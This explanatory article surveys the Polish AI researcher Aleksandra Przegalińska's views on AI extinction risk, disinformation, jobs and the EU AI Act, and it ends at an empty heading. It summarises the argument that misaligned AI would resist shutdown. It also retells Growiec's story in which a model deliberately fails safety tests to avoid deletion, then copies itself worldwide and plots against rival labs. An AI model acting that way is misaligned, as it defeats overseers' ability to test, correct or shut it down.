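# Aleksandra Przegalińska on AI existential risk and regulation

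## Who is Aleksandra Przegalińska, and which debate is she commenting on?

Aleksandra Przegalińska, born in Szczecin in 1982, is a Polish philosopher and AI researcher. She is vice-rector for innovation and AI at Kozminski University, a private business university in Warsaw, and is among the experts Polish journalists most often ask to explain AI. She mainly studies human–AI collaboration, in which people and AI systems work on a task together. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, interviewers have also asked her about larger questions, including whether AI could destroy humanity and what governments should do about it.

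### From virtual beings to AI at work

Przegalińska told Lauterbach (2024), in *Leading Through Disruption*, an interview series from the consultancy The ExCo Group, that her path to AI began with a degree in journalism and an interest in how propaganda works. A philosophy course then introduced her to the question of where the mind ends. She became curious about the limits of the Turing test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell it from a human in written conversation, and about improving chatbots, which she remembers as "miserable" at the time. According to *Aleksandra Przegalińska*, an early profile from the Center for Research on Organizations and Workplaces, she joined research on identity in Second Life, an online world that people enter through avatars, while she was a Fulbright scholar at The New School in New York.

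She also chaired the Audiovisual Working Group for the culture ministry during Poland's 2011 presidency of the EU Council, according to Kozminski University's *Converging Minds* (2025). She told Lauterbach that she returned to research because a diplomat represents a large structure and she wanted to speak for herself.

The University of Warsaw awarded Przegalińska a doctorate in philosophy in 2014 for her thesis, *Phenomenology of Virtual Beings*. She applied phenomenology, which describes how things appear to the person experiencing them, to bots and avatars. Psica (2017) reviewed the book that came out of the thesis in *Świat pod lupą fenomenologa* ("The World Under a Phenomenologist's Magnifying Glass"). In the book, Przegalińska examines two early conversation programs, ELIZA and A.L.I.C.E., and argues that someone chatting with a bot does more than project human traits onto an object.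 The user also tries to understand the bot as a personality, which she likens to what the philosopher Edith Stein called empathy. She concludes that programmers should take into account how this affects users. Psica praised the chapters on philosophy of mind but found little in the book about AI itself, and no clear answer to the question in its subtitle, how phenomenology changed AI.

Her later work moved from philosophy towards experiments and management. In *In the Shades of the Uncanny Valley* (2018), Leon Ciechanowski, Przegalińska and two colleagues had volunteers talk to either a plain text chatbot or one with an animated avatar, measured their bodily reactions, and found that the text chatbot unsettled people less. She was a visiting scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2016–17 and 2019, and worked there at the Center for Collective Intelligence. In 2020 she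 completed her habilitation, the Polish degree above the doctorate, in management at Kozminski University. The president of Poland has since given her the title of professor, the university announced in July in *Prof. Aleksandra Przegalińska receives the title of professor of social sciences* (2026).

Przegalińska wrote several of her books with Dariusz Jemielniak, a management scholar at the same university. After *Collaborative Society* (2020), about cooperation that digital technology makes possible, they turned to AI in companies. In *Strategizing AI in Business and Education*, Przegalinska and Jemielniak (2023) promise a view of the technology that avoids both "rose-colored utopia" and "hyper-apocalyptic gloom". Cambridge University Press put the book online on 21 March 2023, and the best-known letter calling for a pause in AI development is dated a day later, so the phrase cannot be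 a reply to it. They already knew the extinction argument, however. Their bibliography includes Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, which both make the case for worry, and a sceptical essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks on the "deadly sins" of AI prediction.

Przegalińska and Jemielniak (2023) cover much of the same ground in a Polish book from the same year, *AI w strategii* ("AI in Strategy"). They write in the introduction that neither doomsday scenarios like *The Terminator* nor rosy utopias help much in understanding the change under way. They expect people and AI to work together more than they expect machines to take over jobs.

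That expectation is the subject of the book *Converging Minds* (2024), which Przegalińska wrote with Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at Quinnipiac University's business school in the United States. The book covers the use of AI in science, business and everyday life.

### Posts and affiliations

Readers of her interviews meet her under several titles, and most of the institutions concerned confirm them on their own pages.

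At Kozminski University she also heads a centre for research on human–machine interaction. She is a fellow of Harvard's Center for Labor and a Just Economy (CLJE), and her profile there, *Aleksandra Przegalinska*, lists her field as "AI, robots, and the future of work". She was previously a senior research associate at CLJE, and many outlets still use that title.

From March to May 2021 she was a visiting research fellow at the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), according to AIER's *Aleksandra Przegalinska*. AIER, a free-market institute founded in 1933, says its purpose is to educate people about free enterprise, property rights and limited government. Her work on its site includes a conversation about bitcoin and an essay urging people to resist technologies that make decisions for them. Her CV also lists a centre for labour, but neither affiliation indicates what she thinks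 about AI and extinction.

She also advises CampusAI, a Polish company that sells AI training. CampusAI lists her on its "Science Board" and, in its advertising, cites research she led as showing that human–AI collaboration raised efficiency by 40% and work satisfaction by 60%. The company's imprint published *Converging Minds*, and CampusAI describes the book's model of collaboration, from the individual to the team to the wider community, as the foundation of its activity. Escolasoft, a software company, lists her on its supervisory board in *Prof Przegalinska*.

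She also advises the government. On 10 February 2026 Prime Minister Donald Tusk appointed her to the Council for the Future, a group of scientists and business people under the finance minister, Andrzej Domański. gov.pl's *Future Council* (2026) lists the heads of the voice-AI company ElevenLabs and the satellite maker ICEYE among the other members. Tusk's formal order followed on 31 March, in Monitor Polski's *Zarządzenie nr 26 Prezesa Rady Ministrów* (2026). The members are unpaid and advise on turning research into products, attracting private capital and removing barriers to innovation. None of the seven tasks in the order concerns the dangers of AI.

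### The argument about extinction

In the debate journalists ask her about, existential risk means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Participants also often discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all of them.

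The basic argument starts from the fact that leading companies are trying to build such systems. Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than writing its aims into it line by line, and they have no dependable way to check that it ends up with the aims they intended. A capable system with the wrong aim would have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both help with almost any aim. If the system were also far more able than its overseers, they might never get the chance to correct the mistake, and this could end badly even if the system had no hostility toward anyone.

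Critics dispute different steps in that argument. Some doubt that the present way of building AI leads to superintelligence, or that trained systems have stable aims in the relevant sense. Others expect developers to notice failures in weaker systems and fix them in time. Still others complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from near-term harms, the damage AI already does or could soon do, such as disinformation, discrimination and job loss. Someone can make this last complaint, which is about priorities, without thinking the extinction argument is wrong, though the two positions can sound the same in a two-minute interview.

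### Three public statements

Three appeals have given the debate its fixed points, and they differ a good deal in what they demand.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter dated 22 March 2023. The signatories, among them the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Developers would use the time to write shared safety rules for independent experts to audit. The signatories said they were not asking for a halt to AI development in general.

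The Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, followed on 30 May 2023 with a one-sentence statement. It called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement didn't mention a pause or any other policy, which made it easier to sign for people building the technology, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

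In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made the most far-reaching demand of the three, a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it. Unlike the institute's 2023 letter, which specified six months and used one existing model as its threshold, the new demand had no fixed term and applied to a kind of system.

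So "Do you agree with the people who want to stop AI?" is at least three questions. A person could sign the one-sentence 2023 statement and think a pause unworkable, or reject a general pause and still favour a ban on superintelligence. Przegalińska's reactions need to be matched to the specific appeal she was discussing.

### The EU AI Act

The other main reference point in the debate is the EU AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024. The Act sets duties according to the risk of each use of AI, and the European Commission describes four tiers of risk.

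The top tier covers uses the Act bans outright, such as social scoring, where an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and treats them worse for it in unrelated settings, and software that reads employees' emotions at work, unless it serves medical or safety purposes. The second tier covers high-risk systems, which are used where errors can seriously harm health, safety or rights, as in hiring, school admissions or credit. Their makers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. In the third tier, a company must tell people that they are talking to a chatbot, and anyone who publishes a deepfake (a realistic image, recording or video made or altered by AI to show something that did not happen) must generally disclose it. Everything else, from spam filters to most video games, falls in the bottom tier, where the Act adds almost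 no duties.

ChatGPT fitted this scheme badly, because the same model can write a poem or sort job applications. So lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks. Every provider must document its model, publish a summary of the training material and have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them for "systemic risks", reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

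Most of the Act addresses near-term harms, though its preamble touches on extinction risk by listing loss of human control over a model among the possible systemic risks. Someone's praise or criticism of the Act is therefore weak evidence of their view on existential risk.

### What kind of record she has left

Most of her public commentary is in Polish, and much of it is spoken. She has hosted a radio show on technology, *Coś Osobliwego*, whose title puns on the "singularity", the idea of runaway technological progress, and she appears on *Szkło Kontaktowe*, a satirical television programme about the day's politics. Newspapers, business portals and podcasts interview her regularly. There is less material in English, but it includes the conversation with Lauterbach and her author page, *Aleksandra Przegalińska*, at IAI TV, a British ideas outlet.

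Some of the formats leave little room for qualification. The portal naTemat has a series in which a guest gets one question, and in June 2026 hers was whether a human being can take a job back from AI. The headline, which begins *Czy człowiek jest w stanie odebrać pracę AI?*, adds that she knows the answer. Editors normally write headlines, so it would be a mistake to treat that claim as hers.

Paraphrases are more likely to mislead. In *Czy AI oducza nas myśleć?* ("Is AI Unteaching Us to Think?"), which introduces a podcast for the weekly *Polityka*, Cieśla (2026) writes that one can conclude from Przegalińska's remarks that the main challenges in living with new technology still lie in human drives and limitations. That may well be a fair reading, but it is Cieśla's conclusion, and Przegalińska's own words are in the recording.

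Polish press law gives interviewees the right to approve their direct quotations before publication, so speakers have often had a chance to correct their answers in printed interviews, a safeguard that broadcasts lack. Przegalińska's printed answers may also be tidier and more cautious than what she originally said. English texts have other problems. For example, in Lauterbach's transcript she refers to "Large Linguistic Models", which looks like someone's slip for large language models.

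Translation is another difficulty. The Polish word *zagrożenie* can mean a threat, a danger or a hazard, so a speaker who calls AI a *zagrożenie* for humanity may mean extinction or something much milder. Even her Polish books need some care. Wojciech Pędzich translated *AI w strategii* from English, and Przegalińska and Jemielniak had GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, write some of the passages. They edited those passages, set them in a different typeface and took responsibility for them.

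Interviewers also decide what to ask her. If nobody asked her about the October 2025 statement, her silence on it isn't evidence of her position.

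## What does she say about AI destroying humanity, and about pausing it?

In 2019, about three years before ChatGPT, an interviewer for *Academia*, the magazine of the Polish Academy of Sciences, asked Przegalińska which threats from AI were realistic. She named market abuse, hacking and armies of bots that spread false information to sway elections, and she saw problems with autonomous weapons. She said the threats had nothing to do with "AI becoming conscious beings and destroying humanity" (*To Better Grasp Human Nature*, 2019).

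She was talking about the AI of 2019 and may have changed her mind since. But her answer is unusually direct, and her reasoning is fairly clear from the rest of the interview. Her comments on AGI since ChatGPT are vaguer about the danger.

### Machines without minds

In the interview, Przegalińska defined AI as a field that tries to create systems that exhibit intelligence, adapt, and operate effectively in a changing world. She excluded simple tricks like those of early chatbots, which could turn "I have a problem" into "You have a problem?", much as a therapist might, without understanding what the words meant. She thought researchers had moved on from that and were trying to recreate mental functions, such as understanding a sentence.

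In her view, recreating a function did not mean creating a mind. Her example was ToMnet, a network that Google's subsidiary DeepMind was developing to attribute mental states to others. She said it might pick up from non-verbal signals that a speaker was nervous or impatient, but it would not feel or be aware of anything.

She called machine consciousness the "Holy Grail" of AI research but said she wasn't sure she wanted it. She argued that people do not understand their own consciousness and that the concept itself is vague. She said that, "fortunately", she did not expect conscious machines in the near future. In September 2020 the business portal Forsal similarly wrote, in the headline of an interview with her, that current systems were nowhere near consciousness.

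She also offered an explanation for why people fear a machine takeover. Humanlike machines such as the robot Sophia make people anxious, she said, because they don't know whether to classify the machines as alive or dead, whereas a robot that looks like a robot is much less scary. The results of her own chatbot experiment a year earlier were consistent with this.

She wasn't impressed by what machines could do either. She had just watched robots play football in Berlin, "a really pathetic spectacle", and she thought people were much better than machines at logical thinking. Her remark about logic has aged badly. In September 2026 the interviewer in naTemat's *AI przejmie kontrolę nad światem?* ("Will AI Take Control of the World?") asked Marcin Marciniak, a mathematician and dean at the University of Gdańsk, whether AI that solves seemingly impossible problems would take his job too.

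### Who needs AGI?

Przegalińska dismissed both doomsday and utopia in her 2023 books. She later addressed AGI directly in *Who Needs AGI?*, an undated LinkedIn post she wrote with Tamilla Triantoro, her co-author on *Converging Minds*. The post was online by the end of December 2024.

Przegalińska and Triantoro define AGI in the usual way, but add that it might have consciousness or emotions. They ask whether anyone really needs AGI. They would rather developers built AI that complements people by supporting their creativity, improving their decisions and helping with problems "too big or complex for us alone". They come closest to discussing danger when they remark that current AI already drives innovation "without taking over the world".

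This is an opinion about what is worth building. It does not address whether someone will build AGI anyway or what would happen if they did.

The collaborative alternative also has a difficulty, because if an AI system solves a problem too complex for its users, they may be unable to tell whether the solution is sound. This is a small-scale version of the oversight problem that underlies the extinction argument. Przegalińska and Triantoro do not discuss it in the post, and they do not mention superintelligence.

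One copy of the post runs straight into a reader's comment, which could be misquoted as part of the post. The reader thinks humanity "desperately" needs AGI to outgrow and eventually replace a fragile species, while Przegalińska and Triantoro argue nearly the opposite.

### The three appeals

It is unclear whether Przegalińska signed, backed or criticised the 2023 pause letter, the one-sentence statement on extinction or the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. She may well have discussed them on air. Her absence from a list of signatories would not mean she opposed the appeal, because people also leave appeals unsigned when nobody sent them the text or when they dislike one clause.

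Her post on AGI doesn't show whether she would support a ban on superintelligence. Someone who sees no need for AGI might support a ban because they would lose little by it, but they could also think it impossible to enforce or worry that it would give the lead to whichever country ignored it. Przegalińska and Triantoro want developers to change their focus, but they don't say whether anyone should force them to.

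### Does a dangerous machine need a mind?

Przegalińska's 2019 remarks suggest the following argument, though she never set it out formally. Machines would have to become conscious before they could destroy humanity. Nobody understands consciousness, so conscious machines will not arrive soon. The realistic threats therefore come from people who misuse AI.

The claim that machine consciousness is far off is less certain than it sounds. Engineers sometimes get things to work before anyone can explain them. And if nobody knows what consciousness consists of, nobody can say with much confidence how far away it is, or recognise it when it arrives.

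The bigger problem is that Przegalińska assumes a link between consciousness and destruction without defending it. One of her own examples in the interview counts against it. She imagines an AI system that calculates whether she qualifies for a loan but ignores some information that a person would have considered. The bank's employees follow the result blindly, and she has no way to challenge it.

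The damage in this example comes from a bad criterion that no one is in a position to overrule. Nobody means any harm, and the system has no feelings, which is part of her complaint. The bank is using the system for the job it was built for, so this isn't really misuse either. ToMnet raises a similar problem, because a system that can tell when someone is nervous has one of the skills a manipulator needs, and Przegalińska said it could have that skill without being aware of anything.

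A bank can withdraw a bad loan model. For the same kind of mistake to threaten humanity, the system would need both the ability and a reason to resist correction. Those are large additional assumptions, and a critic can reject them, but a system could have such abilities and goals without any inner experience.

Read more charitably, Przegalińska may only have been answering the popular fear that machines will become conscious and turn on their makers, which would fit the interviewer's next question, about why people fear a machine takeover. Her answer works reasonably well against that fear. It does not address the concern that a capable system might pursue the wrong goal, so it would be a mistake to quote it as her reply to researchers who worry about that.

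### Growiec's case for expecting the worst

The economist Jakub Growiec makes the strongest case in Poland for the other side. He advises the National Bank of Poland and lectures at SGH Warsaw School of Economics, according to *Świat ery AGI* (2025) ("The World of the AGI Era"). His *Najlepszy z możliwych światów* (2025) opens with a one-page argument and then turns it into a story.

He starts from the claim that nobody can control modern AI and that "nobody truly understands what happens inside" it (quoted from the English version, *The Best of All Possible Worlds*). Meanwhile, the systems keep improving as developers train larger models on more data with more computing power, a regular pattern that researchers call scaling laws. He relies on other people's forecasts for dates. In February 2025, the median prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus was that AGI would arrive in early 2030,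 and a 2023 estimate was that superintelligence would follow about three years after AGI.

Growiec defines the alignment problem as ensuring that AGI acts in humanity's long-term interest. Nobody has solved it, and he thinks it may have no solution. He concludes that people would probably lose control of AGI, and that this would probably threaten their existence.

In the story, OpenAI is training a model called OnionAI, which works out that it is still in training. A "critical" rating on its safety tests could lead the company to delete it, so it plans its answers in advance and gets some of them wrong on purpose. Two employees notice that a model that excelled on the hardest exams seems oddly harmless on the safety tests. Managers hear about this on a Wednesday, promise to think it over, and approve the release on Friday. Once it has internet access, OnionAI appears to users as a polite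 chatbot offering help while it copies itself to 1,442 locations in 112 countries, plans attacks on rival laboratories and decides to take over the training of its own successor.

OnionAI could do everything in this plot without feeling anything. The employees wonder whether it has acquired strategic *świadomość*, a Polish word that can mean either consciousness or awareness. They mean that the model may detect that it is being tested, which a system could do without experiencing anything. Przegalińska's assurance that conscious machines were not close would therefore not address their worry.

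The weak point in Growiec's argument is the move from saying that nobody can guarantee AGI will act well to saying that it will probably escape control. Plenty of things come without a guarantee and usually turn out fine. He would need to show that training is likely to produce dangerous goals and that developers are likely to miss them, but his summary mostly points to how little anyone understands. The story assumes a model that already has preferences and a long-term plan, which is what many critics doubt. It also gives the model a humanlike inner monologue, and one employee asks a colleague whether he is anthropomorphising it.

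In *Świat ery AGI*, Growiec also considers futures in which people survive. One is "fully automated luxury communism", though he thinks darker outcomes are more likely, including extreme inequality, a humanity divided into castes, and dictatorships run by AGI.

Growiec and Przegalińska do not appear to have answered each other, though they start from a similar observation. The narrator of *Agent 002*, a second story by Growiec (2025), complains that people cannot imagine an intelligence unlike their own. The gods of the ancient Greeks behaved like ancient Greeks, and the aliens in late twentieth-century science fiction had the worries of that period. Przegalińska also thinks people judge machines by their resemblance to humans, but she uses this to explain why people are too frightened, while Growiec's narrator uses it to explain why they fail to see the danger. Both could be right about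 different machines, since people may recoil from a clumsy robot with a face and feel at ease with a far more capable system that only produces text.

Growiec says explicitly that there is still time to stop AI. His characters also argue about it. One employee calls a pause a fantasy, because Google would overtake the company within months and has worse safety procedures. A colleague says that activists want the president to order a pause, and the first employee replies that the Chinese would then win. The colleague suggests a deal between Washington and Beijing, since the Americans managed to talk to the Soviets even in the worst years of the Cold War. The first employee says that might happen in some parallel universe.

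### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 the argument, previously made in essays, became front-page news. Geekweek Interia's *AI może zgładzić ludzkość. Trump uznał te obawy za mistyfikację* ("AI Could Annihilate Humanity. Trump Dismissed the Fears as a Hoax") described researchers and technology executives, including people at Google and Anthropic, warning of an existential risk from uncontrolled AI and calling for off-switches and slower development. Share prices fell. President Trump called the fears a hoax and himself the "Hoax Buster", and said limits would help China.

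Gabiś (2026), in *Jak AI mogłoby doprowadzić do zagłady?* ("How Could AI Lead to Annihilation?"), wrote that the debate had intensified after an employee left Anthropic and said that everyone who builds AI believes it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. One former employee can hardly speak for all of them, but the claim was much stronger than most Polish readers would have been used to hearing from inside the industry.

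Polish commentators disagreed about how seriously to take it. Marciniak told naTemat that such warnings usually appear just when a company is announcing a new model, and that they contain a lot of marketing. The suspicion is reasonable, but companies release models so often that almost any warning will fall near a launch, so the timing proves little. The drop in share prices also counts against the theory, at least if the warnings were meant to impress investors.

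Chrabota (2026), in *AI zaczyna być zagrożeniem jak atom. Potrzebne są podobne ograniczenia* ("AI Is Becoming a Threat Like the Atom. Similar Limits Are Needed"), accepted the warnings as stated. The computer scientist Piotr Sankowski raised a more immediate concern in an interview with Czarnecka (2026), *Czy AI nas zabije?* ("Will AI Kill Us?"). He said people can already use AI models quite effectively to attack computer systems, and can get around some models' safeguards through conversation.

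Przegalińska's position on these warnings is unclear. Her June interview with naTemat came too early to show whether they changed her mind. Her 2019 argument would have been a weak reply to them, because the researchers feared losing control of AI, which could happen whether or not the AI was conscious.

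## Which harms does she put first?

Przegalińska was already worried about disinformation in 2019, before ChatGPT existed, when she made a remark about armies of bots, and she was still discussing it in July 2026. Her comments on jobs have changed more over the same period. She usually describes fairly specifically how each harm comes about, so some of her claims can be checked.

### Fabricated video and fabricated text

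Her July 2026 conversation with *Polityka*, part of the podcast series *Nie jesteśmy bezradni* ("We Are Not Helpless"), was about whether AI tools can protect people from disinformation and manipulation. According to the summary by Cieśla, the host, tools can now distinguish real from fabricated footage fairly precisely. But someone has to decide to use them, and most viewers aren't interested, don't have time or never think of it.

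If so, better detectors alone won't help much. A platform could check videos itself before showing them, so viewers wouldn't have to, but Cieśla doesn't mention whether Przegalińska favours that.

Cieśla adds that it is currently easier to detect a fake recording than to verify written material. One likely reason is that a recording contains more to examine, since a forger has to get the lighting, lip movements and sound right. Verifying a text can mean checking whether a machine wrote it or whether it is true. Software may show that a machine wrote an article without showing whether the article is true, and people have always been able to write false articles unaided.

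Published tests support this comparison less than one might expect. Chandra and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, tested detectors on material that people had shared online in 2024. Leading open-source video detectors scored about half as well as they had on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better but were less accurate than human forensic analysts. For text, Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared several detectors on passages by people and by language models. The best, a commercial product called Pangram, almost never mistook one for the other, even in short passages. Both tests are older than the podcast, and the technology has changed since, so they can't settle which kind of fake was easier to catch in July 2026, but they suggest that the answer depends a great deal on the detector.

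Przegalińska had made a broader claim in February 2024, when she told Lauterbach that deepfakes would have "massive consequences on everything we humans do", but her examples had little to do with lying. One was a conversation with an avatar of Marilyn Monroe. In another, a company that can't afford a brilliant chief technology officer uses a simulation of him, and she wondered how its advice would affect the human team.

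The users in both examples presumably know they are dealing with a copy, so detection software wouldn't help them. The risk is more that they give the copy the authority of the original. Przegalińska said people would interact with digital celebrities, "but to what end – I can't tell".

### Jobs

In 2023 Artur Modliński of the University of Łódź and Przegalińska (as Przegalińska-Skierkowska) published *Człowiek a autonomiczne technologie* ("Humans and Autonomous Technologies") in *Academia*. The article is about autonomous AI and what it lets people do. According to the introductory blurb, which may be an editor's, robots will replace people in arduous jobs within a few years.

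She was more reassuring in Radial's *An interview with Aleksandra Przegalińska, AI Expert and Futurologist, Koźmiński University*. The interview is undated but probably from 2023 or the first weeks of 2024, because Radial, which ships orders for online shops, introduces her as a "future" Harvard fellow and she says video generation doesn't exist yet. She said AI would transform work rather than eliminate jobs and was "more of a challenge than a threat". She expected companies to retrain many of their staff, and thought people and machines together tended to do better than either alone.

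Lauterbach, who had learned consulting by doing routine analysis as a young consultant at McKinsey, asked her how beginners would learn once AI did that work. Przegalińska answered that organisations would deliberately let people learn, even where the technology could take over completely. She said AI would act as a teacher and supervisor, juniors would grow quickly, and the role would depend more on psychological maturity than on technical skill.

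Her answer depends on employers paying to train people whose work they don't need. Some will, but training is expensive and trained people can leave, so each company also has a reason to leave the training to a competitor.

She sounded less relaxed by June 2025, when she told the Polish Press Agency at a technology summit in Warsaw that some programming professions were "disappearing right before our eyes" (Science in Poland, *Przegalińska: Revolution in AI availability happened over 2.5 years*). She thought the change was slightly smaller in management and creative work, where the models were not as good.

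In a second interview from the summit, Science in Poland's *Przegalińska: Artificial intelligence will not make real art disappear*, she said more bluntly that generative AI had "absolutely plundered" the creative industries. She saw this most clearly in advertising. She thought real art would survive and that people might pay extra for things made by humans. She described an advertisement in which a cinema asks a customer whether the film should be "organic", with human actors, or "regular", made entirely by AI. She also wanted technology companies to reach agreements with the artists whose work they train on and pay them a "digital dividend".

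A premium market would mostly help artists whose names already sell. It would do little for someone who designs logos for local shops, because Przegalińska also expects people to keep making their own logos and websites.

The introduction to naTemat's June 2026 interview with her described chief executives quietly counting the jobs they might cut. A companion naTemat article, *Bezpieczny zawód dla młodych w erze AI?* ("A Safe Profession for the Young in the Age of AI?"), gives her career advice. In its paraphrase, she thinks it is a mistake to choose a career purely out of fear of AI, because work matters so much in everyday life. She said that people who are interested in metalwork or carpentry should do it.

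American payroll data fit her reassuring remarks better for older workers than for young ones. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to people of the same age in the least exposed occupations. They used records from the payroll company ADP and adjusted for shocks that hit a whole firm, so that a general hiring freeze would not look like an effect of AI. Employment of young software developers had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older workers in the exposed occupations had held steady or grown. So Przegalińska was right that something serious was happening in programming, but "disappearing" was too strong a word for the profession as a whole.

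The 2025 study also bears on her main research subject, collaboration between people and AI. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to support their own work. This is consistent with her preference for collaboration, but it also means that collaboration depends on employers choosing it, and some don't.

The payroll records don't prove that AI is the cause. Interest rates were also rising in 2022, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

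Still, Przegalińska's claim about juniors now looks doubtful, because AI can teach juniors only if someone hires them. Izabela Grabowska, a professor at Przegalińska's university, warns in Rzeczpospolita's *Za chwilę nie będzie gdzie zdobyć doświadczenia* ("Soon There Will Be Nowhere to Gain Experience", 2026) that AI may limit young people's chances of getting their first work experience. She expects changes for programmers, lawyers, accountants and analysts. Most readers of the 2023 article would not have thought of these desk jobs as arduous work.

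### Learning, thinking and research

In the June 2025 interview about ChatGPT, Przegalińska said it could serve as a kind of tutor and help students prepare. The harm comes when students hand over the task itself, because then they don't learn what it was meant to teach, and their teachers can no longer tell from the finished work who knows the subject.

She left the remedy open at the time. By July 2026, according to Cieśla, she was describing universities that were turning with growing conviction to oral exams. These replace essays, whose authorship is hard to confirm, and sometimes even mass written tests, which students can easily photograph and share. Students can still delegate their coursework, but an oral exam makes that a poor strategy. Oral exams also take far more of a teacher's time and can't be marked anonymously.

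The podcast also covered whether AI makes people unlearn how to think and how chatbots might support critical thinking. Przegalińska had discussed a similar worry about adults with Lauterbach. She said it would be easy to slide into a view that people will "be just managed by technology", accepting whatever it recommends. She wouldn't mind this for choosing a restaurant, but for more important matters she wanted people to pay attention to how a decision is made.

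Her practical example was a chatbot her team at Harvard was building. The team had to define thresholds for when the chatbot should ask the user more questions and when it should hand the task back. This relies less on the user's self-discipline than a deepfake detector does, since the chatbot prompts the user to step in. But it only works if the system can detect when it is likely to fail, so the chatbot won't hand back tasks that it gets wrong with high confidence.

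Her complaint about research is partly about honesty. Scientists had been publishing AI-generated papers in renowned journals without disclosing how they produced them. She told the Polish Press Agency that everyone loses if scientists let themselves produce "a hallucination" instead of knowledge. She blamed their desire to "score" publications and advance their careers, a familiar complaint in Poland, where the science ministry assigns points to journals.

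She wanted scientists to work out where the technology adds value, and said it has a place in chemistry, physics and social research. She also thought a correction had begun, with researchers checking papers more carefully. Disclosure and accuracy need separate checks, because a scientist can declare the use of AI and still publish nonsense. Przegalińska and Jemielniak had disclosed the GPT-3 passages in *AI w strategii* and checked their accuracy.

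### Bias and privacy

She has said much less about algorithmic bias, the systematic unfairness of an AI system towards a group. Her 2019 loan example comes close, but it concerned a single applicant, and she didn't say that the system treated any group worse, although the same design could do that.

There is little on privacy either. Sterniczky opens *To fear or not to fear the robot*, an undated interview for the *Green European Journal*, with a list of concerns that includes micro-targeting, the use of personal data to aim messages at particular people. Przegalińska answers that AI is a scientific and technological topic that is becoming increasingly political. Because Sterniczky raised micro-targeting, its mention doesn't show what Przegalińska would do about it. She told Radial that businesses might prefer local versions of tools like ChatGPT for greater safety. A local version can keep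 data inside a company, but she didn't mention privacy.

### Does she rank these harms above catastrophe?

She ranked the harms explicitly at least once, in the interview with Radial. Asked about opportunities and risks, she said that fears of a *Terminator* scenario were "less immediate" and that "the real threat lies in the potential for misinformation and deep fakes". She then described work as a challenge rather than a threat, so she also ranked misinformation above job loss.

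Her main reason was timing. She also said that the problems of misinformation were "very real" and required regulation, which suggests that the evidence for them mattered too. She didn't say that a catastrophe was impossible or would matter less if it happened, that talk of catastrophe diverts attention from other harms, or that disinformation was easier to fix. In 2019 she had relied more on likelihood, contrasting realistic threats with machines becoming conscious.

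The killer robots in *The Terminator* are also easy to dismiss. Someone can dismiss them and still worry about a polite system like the one in Growiec's story, and Przegalińska didn't say where she would rank that risk.

How often she mentions a harm is much weaker evidence. The *Polityka* episode was about disinformation, naTemat asked about work, and the Polish Press Agency asked whether art would disappear, so counting her answers would mostly measure editors' interests. Even her remark to Lauterbach about "massive consequences" answered a question about trends in AI and employment, and she wasn't comparing deepfakes with extinction.

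One reasonable argument for her ranking is that people can study a harm that is already happening, try a remedy and see whether it works, whereas precautions against an unprecedented event are much harder to test. But a ranking by immediacy goes out of date as the technology improves, and hers is probably about three years old. Immediacy is also a poor guide to when work should start. If a safeguard takes ten years to develop and the danger is eight years away, waiting until the danger is immediate leaves too little time.

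Society can also work on both kinds of harm, and concern about one need not reduce concern about the other. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. However, the experiments measured public opinion, and regulators with limited staff still have to decide which harms to prioritize.

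Some safeguards address both present harms and existential risk. Independent testers who try to get a model to break its rules may find weaknesses that a propagandist could exploit, as well as signs that the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Staff with the authority and knowledge to overrule an AI system could have helped the loan applicant in Przegalińska's example, and they would matter even more if the system were running a power grid. Other safeguards address only one of the two, such as oral exams, which won't help anyone control a superintelligence, or a ban on building superintelligence, which wouldn't affect today's deepfakes.

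## What rules does she want, and what does she think of the EU AI Act?

Przegalińska wants at least some regulation of AI. She told Radial in about 2023 that misinformation was a serious enough problem to require it. It is unclear whether she thinks the EU AI Act is the right regulation, or whose side she took when France, Germany and Italy tried to exempt the models behind chatbots from binding duties, before EU negotiators settled the Act's main terms in December 2023.

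She consulted for the European Parliament on a 2019 briefing, *State of the Art and Future of Artificial Intelligence*. It is unclear what she recommended. The briefing can't contain an assessment of the EU AI Act, because the European Commission only proposed the Act in April 2021.

But she has made narrower requests that can be compared with the Act. One is that technology companies pay artists a "digital dividend." The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect copyright holders' decisions to opt out of data mining. An illustrator might also learn from a training summary that a provider used a site that hosts her drawings, but the Act doesn't entitle her to any money. Przegalińska didn't say whether she wanted a law to force companies to pay, but those that already have the pictures have little reason to do so voluntarily.

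She also complained that scientists publish AI-generated papers without saying so. The Act requires disclosure of AI-written text on matters of public interest, but exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. Most journal articles would qualify for this exemption, so requiring disclosure falls to journals and universities.

### What applies in late 2026

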